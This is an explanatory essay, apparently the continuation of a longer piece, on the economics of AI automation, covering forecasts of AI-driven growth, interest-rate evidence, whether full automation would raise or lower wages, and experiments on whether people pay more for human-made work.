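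The calculation also leaves out what happens to the money that owners don't spend. Normally, extra saving lowers interest rates until firms borrow and invest it. Imas therefore adds investment and finds that it would have to exceed half of output to keep the economy at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to produce that much investment, output drops to about 37. On this point the account conflicts most directly with Binder's robot economy, in which owners reinvest most of what the machines produce.

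Imas concludes that negative growth is unlikely, because it would require almost complete automation, owners whose wants are already satisfied, few new investment opportunities and governments that do nothing, all at once. A milder outcome, in which weak demand keeps AI-driven growth towards the low end of forecasts, is much more plausible.

Output could also shrink because people save too little. In the model in *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019), people work when young, save part of their wages and live on those savings when old. The economy uses equipment and computer code to produce "corn", which represents everything machines can make, and human labour alone to produce "prayers", which represent personal services. Then an invention makes code last longer.

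At first this causes a boom. Programmers earn more because their code stays useful, and they save more, so the economy accumulates equipment. But the old code eventually competes with new programmers. Benzell and colleagues give the example of Junior, a chess program so strong that beating human players no longer requires hiring programmers. Programmers move into personal services, and wages fall. Young people then save less, the stock of equipment shrinks, and output can end up lower than before the invention.

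Imas reports one of their simulations, in which young people save 20% of their income and the share of code that survives from one generation to the next rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its original level. Wages fall by 25% and the stock of equipment by 65%. If young people save 85% instead, the same change leaves people permanently better off.

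The decline therefore happens only if the saving rate is low, code is a poor substitute for equipment, and parents don't leave their children enough to make up for lower wages. If people cared about their descendants as much as themselves, scarce equipment would raise interest rates and they would save more. Benzell and colleagues think there is strong evidence that people are not this generous. But each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have a long time to notice that the country is running out of equipment. The generation that owns the first durable code also gains, so a government could tax some of that gain and invest it for the young.

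A fully automated economy could decline for the same reason. The machines in the earlier example each produce output worth their own cost in a year and wear out at 10% a year, so total output shrinks whenever people save less than 10% of it.

The two accounts require owners to behave in opposite ways. In Benzell's model, the old spend everything, so too little is left to replace equipment. In Imas's, owners hold on to their money and nobody invests it. Owners who reinvest most of their income would avoid both problems, as long as they could find something worth building.

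## How much growth do economists, forecasters and markets expect?

Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that American companies' spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37% in the third quarter of 2026. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, nearly twice the rate of the quarter before, according to Mutikani (2026) in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*.

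But a data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not anyone later uses it profitably. Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better guide to AI's own effect on the economy.

### Productivity so far

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only small effects on economy-wide productivity so far, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless expect large and lasting effects later, because AI resembles earlier technologies that spread widely, kept improving and led to further inventions.

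Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that business productivity rose 2.4% over the whole year, close to its average growth of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019 and 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth in the third quarter looks stronger, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. That is an increase of 1.2% in three months, and the first estimate was 0.9%, so a single quarter is a shaky basis for any conclusion.

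AI's effect may be easier to see in particular industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the rest of the economy. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that AI use is widespread but shallow. The executives believed that AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains.

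### One formula, two forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth differ greatly, even when economists use the same method. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that it would add about 0.7. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs behind the two estimates.

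| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Part of these that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The gain is simply the product of the four inputs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

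The tenfold gap comes from three moderate disagreements, by factors of 3, 2.2 and 1.5, multiplied together. If Acemoglu had accepted the 60% in the first row and kept his other numbers, his forecast would have risen only to 2%.

Both forecasts are dated in one respect, because their inputs depend on what AI can do, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024. In July 2026, Acemoglu signed an open letter asking policymakers to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" (Fortune, 2026). Signing it doesn't amount to forecasting a growth rate, but it is a reason for caution in quoting his 2024 number as his current view.

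The formula is reasonable for small changes but unsuitable for full automation, partly because it limits the possible gain. If AI could do every task and reduced its labour cost to zero, the first three inputs would all be 100%, and Aghion and Bunel's version would give a one-time gain of 57%. In a robot economy, output can double repeatedly, but the formula leaves out the extra machines that people build when machines become more useful. It also counts only cost savings, while Baslandze and colleagues found that firms' gains so far seem to come mainly from innovation and new demand.

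### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published a more elaborate model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and some of the model's inputs come from its own data on how people use Claude. However, outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, and only the most extreme of the model's three scenarios reaches the double-digit growth that Anthropic's chief executive has talked about.

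The model begins much as Acemoglu's does. It multiplies the share of work tasks that AI can affect by the share of cases in which people actually use it, then by the productivity gain and by labour's 60% share of income. In the middle scenario this gives

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.032

or a productivity gain of about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57% gain on each task.) Higher productivity raises the return on capital, so people invest more, and by 2030 the capital stock is 14% larger than it would have been without AI. The extra capital accounts for most of the difference between the 3% gain in productivity and the 8% gain in GDP.

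AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. When it takes over some of their tasks, some of these workers have to look for jobs elsewhere. Unemployment rises because the search takes time.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
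| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth would be 2% and unemployment 3.8%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4% of tasks (14% × 10%) in mid-2026. Over three and a half years, that share would have to nearly triple to match the modest scenario and rise more than twentyfold to match the extreme one.

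The 15% growth in the extreme scenario is a transitional rate, reached while AI is taking over more tasks. Once AI does 30% of all tasks, its share can only about double before it is doing all cognitive work. Growth would then depend on AI getting better at tasks it already does. The model stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out robots.

It also leaves out most of the feedback from automated research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound. The GDP gain in the extreme scenario ranges from 21% to 43%, depending on how readily the supply of capital expands.

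Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. The data can't yet settle this, because almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek told Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two should show how fast AI is improving and spreading. The recent jump in GDP is poor evidence for any scenario, because the model leaves out the boost to demand from building data centres.

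The official labour share for American business fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The model starts from a conventional 60%, so only changes in the two figures are comparable.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new job. Views varied widely. For example, 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would.

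The researchers then ran the model on the responses of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and half of the results lay between about 3% and 10%. These are not the respondents' own growth forecasts. Someone who thinks AI will handle most office tasks may never have considered what that implies for GDP, and might reject the model's result.

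### Company leaders and economists

People who run or work at AI companies often expect far more. Moll and Imas collect several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that annual growth could reach 30% or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year. That seems uncharitable, since two doublings in a decade would require growth of only 15% a year.

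Economists' forecasts are much lower. The largest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and members of the public about the American economy. The median growth forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2% typical of official forecasts.

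On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% chance, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Machines' abilities in this scenario come close to full automation, although the researchers reminded respondents that adoption could take longer. Even then, the median economist expected growth of just 3.5%.

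| Forecast | Growth per year | Economy after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the survey by Karger and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.3 |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.5–1.6 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 2.6–4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 14 |

Convincing economists that AI will advance rapidly would raise their median growth forecast by only one percentage point. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run disagreements were mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The survey closed in February 2026, and many respondents would probably now consider rapid progress more likely, but by their own reasoning that shouldn't change their growth forecasts much.

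The economists were less certain about growth in the rapid scenario. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. That leaves roughly a one in ten chance of growth above 7% if the scenario occurs. Since the scenario has a 14% chance, the probability of both is little more than 1%. Their reasons for not expecting faster growth were mostly slow adoption, ageing populations, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a rich country.

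The last of these reasons is weaker than the others. No rich country has ever had machines like those in the rapid scenario, so past growth rates can't show what such machines would do. Calculations of how fast a robot economy could copy itself imply much higher growth, provided that people build one. The question respondents answered covered every step from invention to GDP, and they may have expected one of those steps to fail. But a median of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with any model in which machines can replace workers across the economy.

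The company leaders may be wrong for a different reason. Moll and Imas suspect that the leaders extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed nearly everything, and that some are thinking wishfully. The AI company employees who took part in the survey gave the same median as everyone else, 2.5%, which supports the idea that the public forecasts are unrepresentative.

A more recent, narrower survey, published by the *Financial Times* in October, found that 54% of 94 economists expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. 冷眸 (2026) points out in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* that this is a share of respondents, not a growth rate. Global productivity growth has fallen to about 0.8% a year in the 2020s, so even an extra half a percentage point would count as significant.

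At the end of November another panel of macroeconomists forecast continued growth, with the next American recession most likely to start in 2029 or later. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), they thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause of a recession. These economists therefore see AI over the next few years mainly as an investment boom that could end.

### A bet on 15%

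Moll has bet that real American GDP per person will not rise by 15% or more in any year through 2033, measured from the previous peak. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a rise. At those odds, a bet on explosive growth breaks even on average if the chance of it is 20%.

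Moll would win even if the economy grew by 10% every year until 2033 and almost doubled, so his victory would not refute Amodei's forecast, at least in its lower range. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, he would lose the bet by about 2030. The scenario's 15.4% growth is a continuous rate, equal to 16.6% a year, and population growth subtracts only a fraction of a percentage point.

Bets on explosive growth are also an imperfect measure of belief. The winner would be paid in a world where most things are cheap and many people may be rich, so the money would matter less. A sensible person might therefore demand better odds than their real opinion justifies. The same reasoning applies to everyone who saves or borrows, and it can be used to test what financial markets expect.

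### What interest rates can reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should already be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. They argued that fear of a catastrophe would have the same effect, since people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Low rates would therefore be evidence that investors expect neither outcome.

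Economists commonly write the relationship as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption per person

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With θ = 1 and impatience of 1%, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies a rate of 21%.

Investors are uncertain, though, and this weakens the test considerably. Suppose growth either stays at 2% for 30 years or jumps to 20% after ten. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 41 cents today in the slow future and 1 cent in the fast one. An investor who gives the fast future a 20% chance will pay

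0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 1 = 33 cents

which corresponds to an interest rate of 3.7%.

| Chance of explosive growth after ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15% |

A long-term bond's price depends mostly on what happens if growth stays slow, because the bond is worth little if growth is explosive. Long-term rates can therefore show that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but the rates would be nearly the same whether investors saw a one-in-five chance of it or none.

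Interest rates are rising in late 2026, but there is little sign that expectations of explosive growth are the cause. Mutikani reported on 8 December that the Federal Reserve would probably raise its main rate to between 4% and 4.25%. That is an overnight rate and is not adjusted for inflation, so it mostly reflects current conditions.

The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (August 2026) looks at real rates more directly and finds that AI is pushing them up moderately. The five largest investors in data centres spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion in 2027. But people are building fewer homes, so total private investment has stayed roughly constant as a share of GDP since 2018, which offsets much of the pressure on rates. Cristina Arellano, an economist there, adds that the underlying real rate depends more on growth in consumption than in output,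 as in the formula above. The technology sector produces about 15% of American output but accounts for 7% of consumption.

Interest rates would rise far more if investors were certain of explosive growth than if they saw a one in five chance of it. A one in five chance would add less than a percentage point to the 30-year rate, and the housing slump or the fight against inflation could easily hide that increase.

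Christiano discussed the same objection with a reader of his essay. He agreed that market prices reflect little expectation of an AI boom, but did not think this was independent evidence. Investors in 30-year bonds get almost no feedback on whether their view of the distant future is right, and anyone who bets against the consensus has to tie up money for a very long time. He concluded that bond prices mostly reflect what educated people generally believe about growth, so they showed only that his view was unusual. He had bet a small part of his own savings against long-term US government bonds.

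The reader answered that if markets can't price the distant future, they can't price shares either, because only about 20% of the stock market's value comes from the next ten years of dividends. Christiano thought the figure was closer to 40%, counting share buybacks. He also argued that frequent news about profits keeps companies' share prices in line with one another but does much less to correct the level of the whole market.

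His defence is weaker for forecasts of explosive growth in the next few years, because investors would find out sooner whether they were right and the effect on rates would be larger. A one in five chance that growth jumps to 20% in three years' time would raise the ten-year real rate from 3% to about 4.5%.

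## Would full automation lower wages?

Nearly every economic model implies that full automation would raise output per worker enormously and push the labour share towards zero. Average pay is the product of the two, so it could rise or fall. Christiano was confident that it would fall, because no employer will pay a person more than an equally good machine costs. He was right about employers, but his conclusion depends on the machine costing less than people earn now. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell argues that economic theory alone can't tell us whether it will.

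### The robot that runs on a kilowatt-hour

Many people reason that nobody will pay them a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. They are right if only their occupation is automated. If robots can do bookkeeping and nothing else, bookkeeping becomes plentiful, its price falls, and bookkeepers earn less.

If robots can do everything, the price of running one will rise. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 15 cents and lets a robot do an hour's work worth $30. Anyone with an idle robot would pay far more than 15 cents for that electricity, so the owners of robots and power stations can charge up to $30 between them for the hour's work. At that price, a person who asks for $30 an hour is no more expensive than the robot, and the owners become very rich without making the worker poorer.

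If such profits lead investors to build more robots and power stations, whether the price of an hour's work falls depends on returns to scale. With constant returns, an hour's work is still worth $30 as long as equipment grows along with the robots, and the newest robot earns as much as the first. If returns are decreasing, each additional robot adds less than the one before, and the value of an hour's work falls for both robots and people. The kilowatt-hour argument depends on an unstated assumption that the whole economy has decreasing returns.

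Trammell's summary combines returns to scale with the ease of substitution to describe what happens to wages when machines become very plentiful but workers' productivity stops improving.

| | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | Rise | Rise |
| Constant returns | Rise | Could go either way |
| Decreasing returns | Could go either way | Fall |

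Trammell's example of imperfect substitutes with constant returns is

Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

where A and B measure how productive machines and workers are. The wage is

B × (1 + √(AK ÷ BL))

In the earlier example with an elasticity of two, the wage is 2B when machines provide as much effective work as people (AK = BL) and 11B when they provide a hundred times as much. Wages rise 5.5-fold, while the labour share falls from 50% to 9%. Wages rise because people still do some things slightly differently from machines, and the machines make those things more valuable.

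With perfect substitutes and decreasing returns, the example becomes

Y = √(AK + BL)

and the wage is B ÷ (2√(AK + BL)). If total inputs rise from 100 to 10,000, the wage drops from B/20 to B/200. Output rises tenfold while wages fall tenfold. Half of all income goes to the owners of whatever people can't make more of, such as land.

Many workers could also lose much of their pay even if the average wage doesn't fall. If machines replace some kinds of worker perfectly and others imperfectly, and people can't switch between kinds of work, pay may fall for the first group and rise for the second. Trammell notes that full automation could lower almost everyone's wages in this way, even with constant returns.

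### Too many robots, too little land

Barnett (2025) argues for decreasing returns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Before the Industrial Revolution, farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly, so population growth kept pushing wages back to subsistence. Machines that can replace workers would act like a second population that grows much faster than the human one.

Barnett accepts that innovation could outpace the crowding and raise wages for many years after such machines are common, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology approaches its physical limits, adding more machines only increases the crowding.

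When production depended on human workers, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died, workers became scarce and wages recovered. Machines could stay in use at any wage that covered their energy and upkeep, which might be much less than a person needs to survive. Landowners could then earn more by hosting computers than by growing food, and a day's pay might no longer buy enough food for the day.

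Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He doesn't predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. He thinks we are far from the physical limits of technology, so those limits do little to support the 20-year figure. That figure must depend mainly on companies copying AI workers much faster than anyone can build the factories, roads and railways that make work productive. He admits that the same AI workers could help to build them.

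As with growth, how far wages fall depends on how easily other inputs can replace land. Suppose landowners receive 5% of income today, the combined workforce of people and machines grows a hundredfold along with its equipment, and technology does not improve. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity between land and everything else | Change in wages | Landowners' share of income |
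|---|---|---|
| 1 | −21% | 5% |
| 0.5 | −97% | 84% |

If average pay is $60,000 and subsistence costs $1,000 a year, wages would have to fall by a factor of 60 to reach subsistence. At an elasticity of 0.5, that happens once the workforce has grown about 140-fold. At an elasticity of one, the workforce would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^35, which is impossible on this planet. The share of income going to natural resources has been steady over the past half-century, which favours an elasticity of one, but those decades saw nothing close to a hundredfold expansion. Subsistence would also become more expensive if food needs more land than other goods do.

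People and machines may not be perfect substitutes either. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for wages to rise when land has an elasticity of one and all new technology goes into machines. In terms of the elasticity between machines and workers, it is

elasticity < 1 ÷ land's share of income

With a land share of 5%, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. An elasticity of 20 is very close to perfect substitution, so even small differences between people and machines would protect wages from mild crowding. If there are no differences, wages eventually stop growing even when technology improves people and machines equally, because owners keep adding machines until crowding cancels the gain.

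Barnett commented on Trammell's post that the two had reached almost the same conditions. Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic, because wages can fall even without a shortage of land.

### Who gets the equipment?

Workers earn more when they have good tools. If the money that would buy a delivery driver a new van earns more in a factory without people, the driver will have to manage with the old one. Trammell and Korinek call technology that has this effect "labor-depleting", and represent it with two sectors:

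Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α × (BL)^(1−α)

Owners put a fraction z of their capital into equipment for people. The rest goes into production without people, where each unit of capital yields A. They move capital between the two until both earn the same return. As robots improve and A rises, only the most useful tools for people remain worth paying for. The wage is proportional to

B ÷ A^(α/(1−α))

With α at its usual value of one third, the exponent on A is one half. If robots become four times as productive while B, the technology that helps workers, stays constant, people lose seven eighths of their equipment and their wages halve. Wages rise only if B grows at more than α/(1−α) times the rate of robot technology. So if robots improve by 10% a year, technology for workers has to improve by more than 5%. If both improve by 10%, wages grow by about 5% a year, while total output grows much faster.

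The same competition for capital explains why wages could rise or fall when people and robots are perfect substitutes with constant returns. Trammell and Korinek compare such robots to immigrants with the same skills as the native population. Immigration of this kind doesn't change wages in the long run, because people save and invest until the newcomers have as much equipment as everyone else. But robots are capital too, so investors can buy either equipment or another robot. By the same reasoning that showed when a robot becomes worth building, the best mix gives each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half the price of a robot. If general technology stays as it is today, long-run wages depend on the price of a robot.

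| Price of a robot | Equipment per worker | Wage (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $850,000 | $425,000 | 1 |
| $106,000 | $53,000 | 0.5 |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | 0.33 |

More saving doesn't raise wages, because owners divide it between robots and equipment in the same proportions. Cheaper robots lower wages even with constant returns, so the kilowatt-hour argument is partly right, but it greatly overstates the effect. If robots become a thousand times cheaper, wages fall to a tenth of their previous level.

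In the last row, the return on capital is about nine times today's. This is the exception Simon allowed for, in which interest rates rise sharply. General technology would have to triple to return wages to their starting level. If robot prices halved every two years, as computer prices do in Hanson's model, technology would have to improve by slightly more than 12% a year to keep wages constant.

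Trammell and Korinek attach no probabilities to these cases. Once machines do most of the work, companies seem likely to put more effort into improving them than into improving tools for people, which is a reason to expect lower wages. Wages still might not fall, because better materials, medicines and energy sources would help both people and machines.

### What a worker saves in computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about pay, though not about labour's share of income. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, which for physical work includes energy and machinery. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

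Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. The amount of supplementary work, such as hospitality, literature and crafts, can stay the same while the economy keeps growing, and its price still has a limit. He suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

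An invented economy of a hundred people shows how the model works. Each person can do one unit of accounting or one unit of nursing a year, and a unit of output requires one unit of accounting and one of nursing. One chip can replace a person in accounting, but it takes ten chips to replace a person in nursing.

| Chips | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 9% |
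| 1,000,000 | 91,000 | 0.91 | 0.1% |

Once machines do both jobs, a unit of output takes eleven chips. A nurse does the work of ten of them and so earns 10/11 (0.91) of a unit of output. In Restrepo's general result, the wage also equals the value of the compute needed to replace a worker in the task hardest for computers. The wage stays positive because compute is scarce and has other uses. But it no longer depends on the size of the economy, and as the number of chips grows, nearly all income goes to their owners.

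This limit also applies to supplementary work. If pay for it rose above the cost of doing it with compute, employers would automate it. Some of it may never be automated, but only because enough people want to do it to keep the pay below that cost.

The result is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively best. The hundred people all become nurses, because there they save ten chips instead of one. The machines do both jobs, because if they left all nursing to people, they would produce ever more accounts for an economy that was short of nurses. Restrepo points out that the standard theory does not require full specialisation on both sides. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it produces both goods and its costs determine their prices. AI would be the larger partner. Barnett adds that comparative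 advantage guarantees people some gain from trading with machines, but the gain may be too small for them to buy food.

Labour's share of income could become very small within about 30 years. Restrepo puts all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and the human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would then equal between 8,000 and 8 million times today's computers. If the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, it would match humanity's brainpower in 11 to 19 years. Labour could still earn up to half of all income at that point, but at most about 0.02% a decade later.

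Restrepo concludes that average pay ends up at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a thousand workers each produced $50,000 before AI, and the AI economy pays them only $40,000. They could still work as before in a zone without AI. The zone would produce $50 million and the rest of the economy would lose $40 million, so an employer could profit by hiring them to work there, and competition would raise their pay to $50,000.

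This only works if the workers need nothing except one another. If each of them also needs land or equipment that an AI company would rent for $30,000 a year, only $20,000 is left for wages. Restrepo acknowledges this problem for scarce resources, but replies that AI could expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and income from such resources would still rise. A higher total does little for someone who owns no land. Equipment raises the same problem, which is why his result is compatible with Trammell's, in which wages fall because capital has better uses.

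In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would benefit. His comparison starts from an economy with no automation, but ours is already partly automated. In the example of the accountants and nurses, when machines can do accounting but not nursing, all hundred people nurse, output is 100 and the wage is 1. Automating nursing then lowers the wage to 0.91. If replacing a nurse took only one chip, the wage would fall to 0.5, the same as before there were any machines. Further automation can therefore halve wages in a partly automated economy without contradicting Restrepo's result.

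Thompson and colleagues also doubt that labour and compute alone would give constant returns, because minerals could limit growth and people want different things as they get richer, not just more of everything. They warn that extreme inequality could give the owners of AI companies enough political power to stop paying workers what they add to output. They also question whether compute will keep growing, because chip components are approaching atomic scale and algorithms can only improve so far. If compute stopped growing early, people would keep some of the bottleneck work, and their wages would still depend on how scarce their labour was.

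Restrepo may be too cautious about wage growth. In most of the chapter, wages level off because only the amount of compute grows, but he then lets AI do science too. With his formula for research and β = 3, compute that grows by 30% a year makes technology grow by 10% and output by 40%. If new technology improves human work as much as machine work, as his equations assume, wages also grow by 10% a year. Workers then become much richer, although their wages still grow more slowly than output.

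### The horse comparison

People who expect wages to collapse often compare workers to horses, which lost most of their work to tractors and cars. Trammell and Korinek find the comparison less gloomy, because total spending on horses, adjusted for inflation, has risen and fallen with taste and technology without approaching zero, even though horses now do a far smaller share of all tasks. The same is true of sailing boats. People kept buying both for pleasure after better machines had taken over transport.

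That is only partly reassuring, because total spending on horses can hold steady while demand for each horse falls. When horses' work was no longer worth the price of their feed, owners bred fewer of them, and the remaining spending was spread over fewer animals. The human population won't shrink in the same way when employers need fewer workers, so pay depends on how much customers will spend on human work for each person who wants a job.

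In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects people to spend heavily on the "relational sector", which Imas described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as goods and services that are worth more because a human was involved. The essay's examples include teachers, nurses, therapists, tailors and live performers. Imas also cites Starbucks, which hired more baristas after deciding that it had automated its cafés too much.

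Imas argues that automation makes people richer by making ordinary goods cheap, and that richer people buy more human attention. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much higher for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. But people do not buy restaurant meals or education only for the human contact, and today they usually cannot get them without it.

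### Do people pay more for human work?

Imas bases part of the argument on experiments about exclusivity. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, asked people how much they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenters announced that they would bar some participants at random from buying one, the others offered nearly 50% more. In another of their experiments, a hundred people stated what they would pay for an art print, and the median offer was 50% higher if only sixty of them would get the chance to buy. (Imas's essay says that such offers "roughly doubled", which is more than the paper's summary of these results supports.)

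Newer work by Graelin Mandel and Imas compares people with machines, which neither earlier experiment did. They had people bid for art prints and found that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Bidders seemed to feel that a machine could always make another one. This gives human artists a real advantage, but it comes from rarity, and most workers can't make their living from one-off originals.

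*Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many studies in which people rate the same painting or piece of music lower when they believe a machine made it, even when they can't tell the difference. A study from Columbia Business School used 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in similar styles, and concluded that human artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly distinguishing their work from AI's.

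However, opinions and ratings may not predict what people do. Abel and Johnson gave people a short story and told some of them that AI had written it. Almost 40% of participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story than for a human one, but their actual choices didn't reflect this, and they spent just as long reading.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the most thorough test with real money. In a small market with 1,025 participants, some people designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, while another AI designed games on its own. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game and 37 cents to play a human-designed one. Professional designers' games drew higher offers than amateurs' games but lower offers than the AI's. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for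 the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. That 0.8-cent difference is well within the margin of error. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

These results undermine the idea that people will pay extra for any product because a human made it. They are much weaker evidence about nursing or live music, because a one-minute game from a stranger involves no contact with its designer. The human designers also used AI. The evidence so far suggests that people pay a premium for rare objects but little or none for things that anyone can copy. None of these experiments tested personal care, where a preference for people would matter most for employment.

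### Is labour a luxury?

Trammell examines the strongest theoretical case for human services in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so nobody needs human services to live well. But only machine-made goods become more plentiful. If L stays at 1, spending changes as follows.

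| Machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have nearly everything machines can offer, they would value a ticket to a concert by human musicians more than another warehouse of machine-made goods. The labour share of income would then rise towards 100%, even if people cared only mildly about human services. Most growth models miss this possibility because they treat everything people buy as a single good.

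Trammell nevertheless thinks it probably won't happen, because other things besides human attention will stay scarce. People will also compete for unspoilt beaches and patented products, and governments will compete for military superiority, which depends on having more military power than their rivals. Mining already accounts for about as much of American GDP (1.2%) as arts, entertainment and recreation combined (1.1%).

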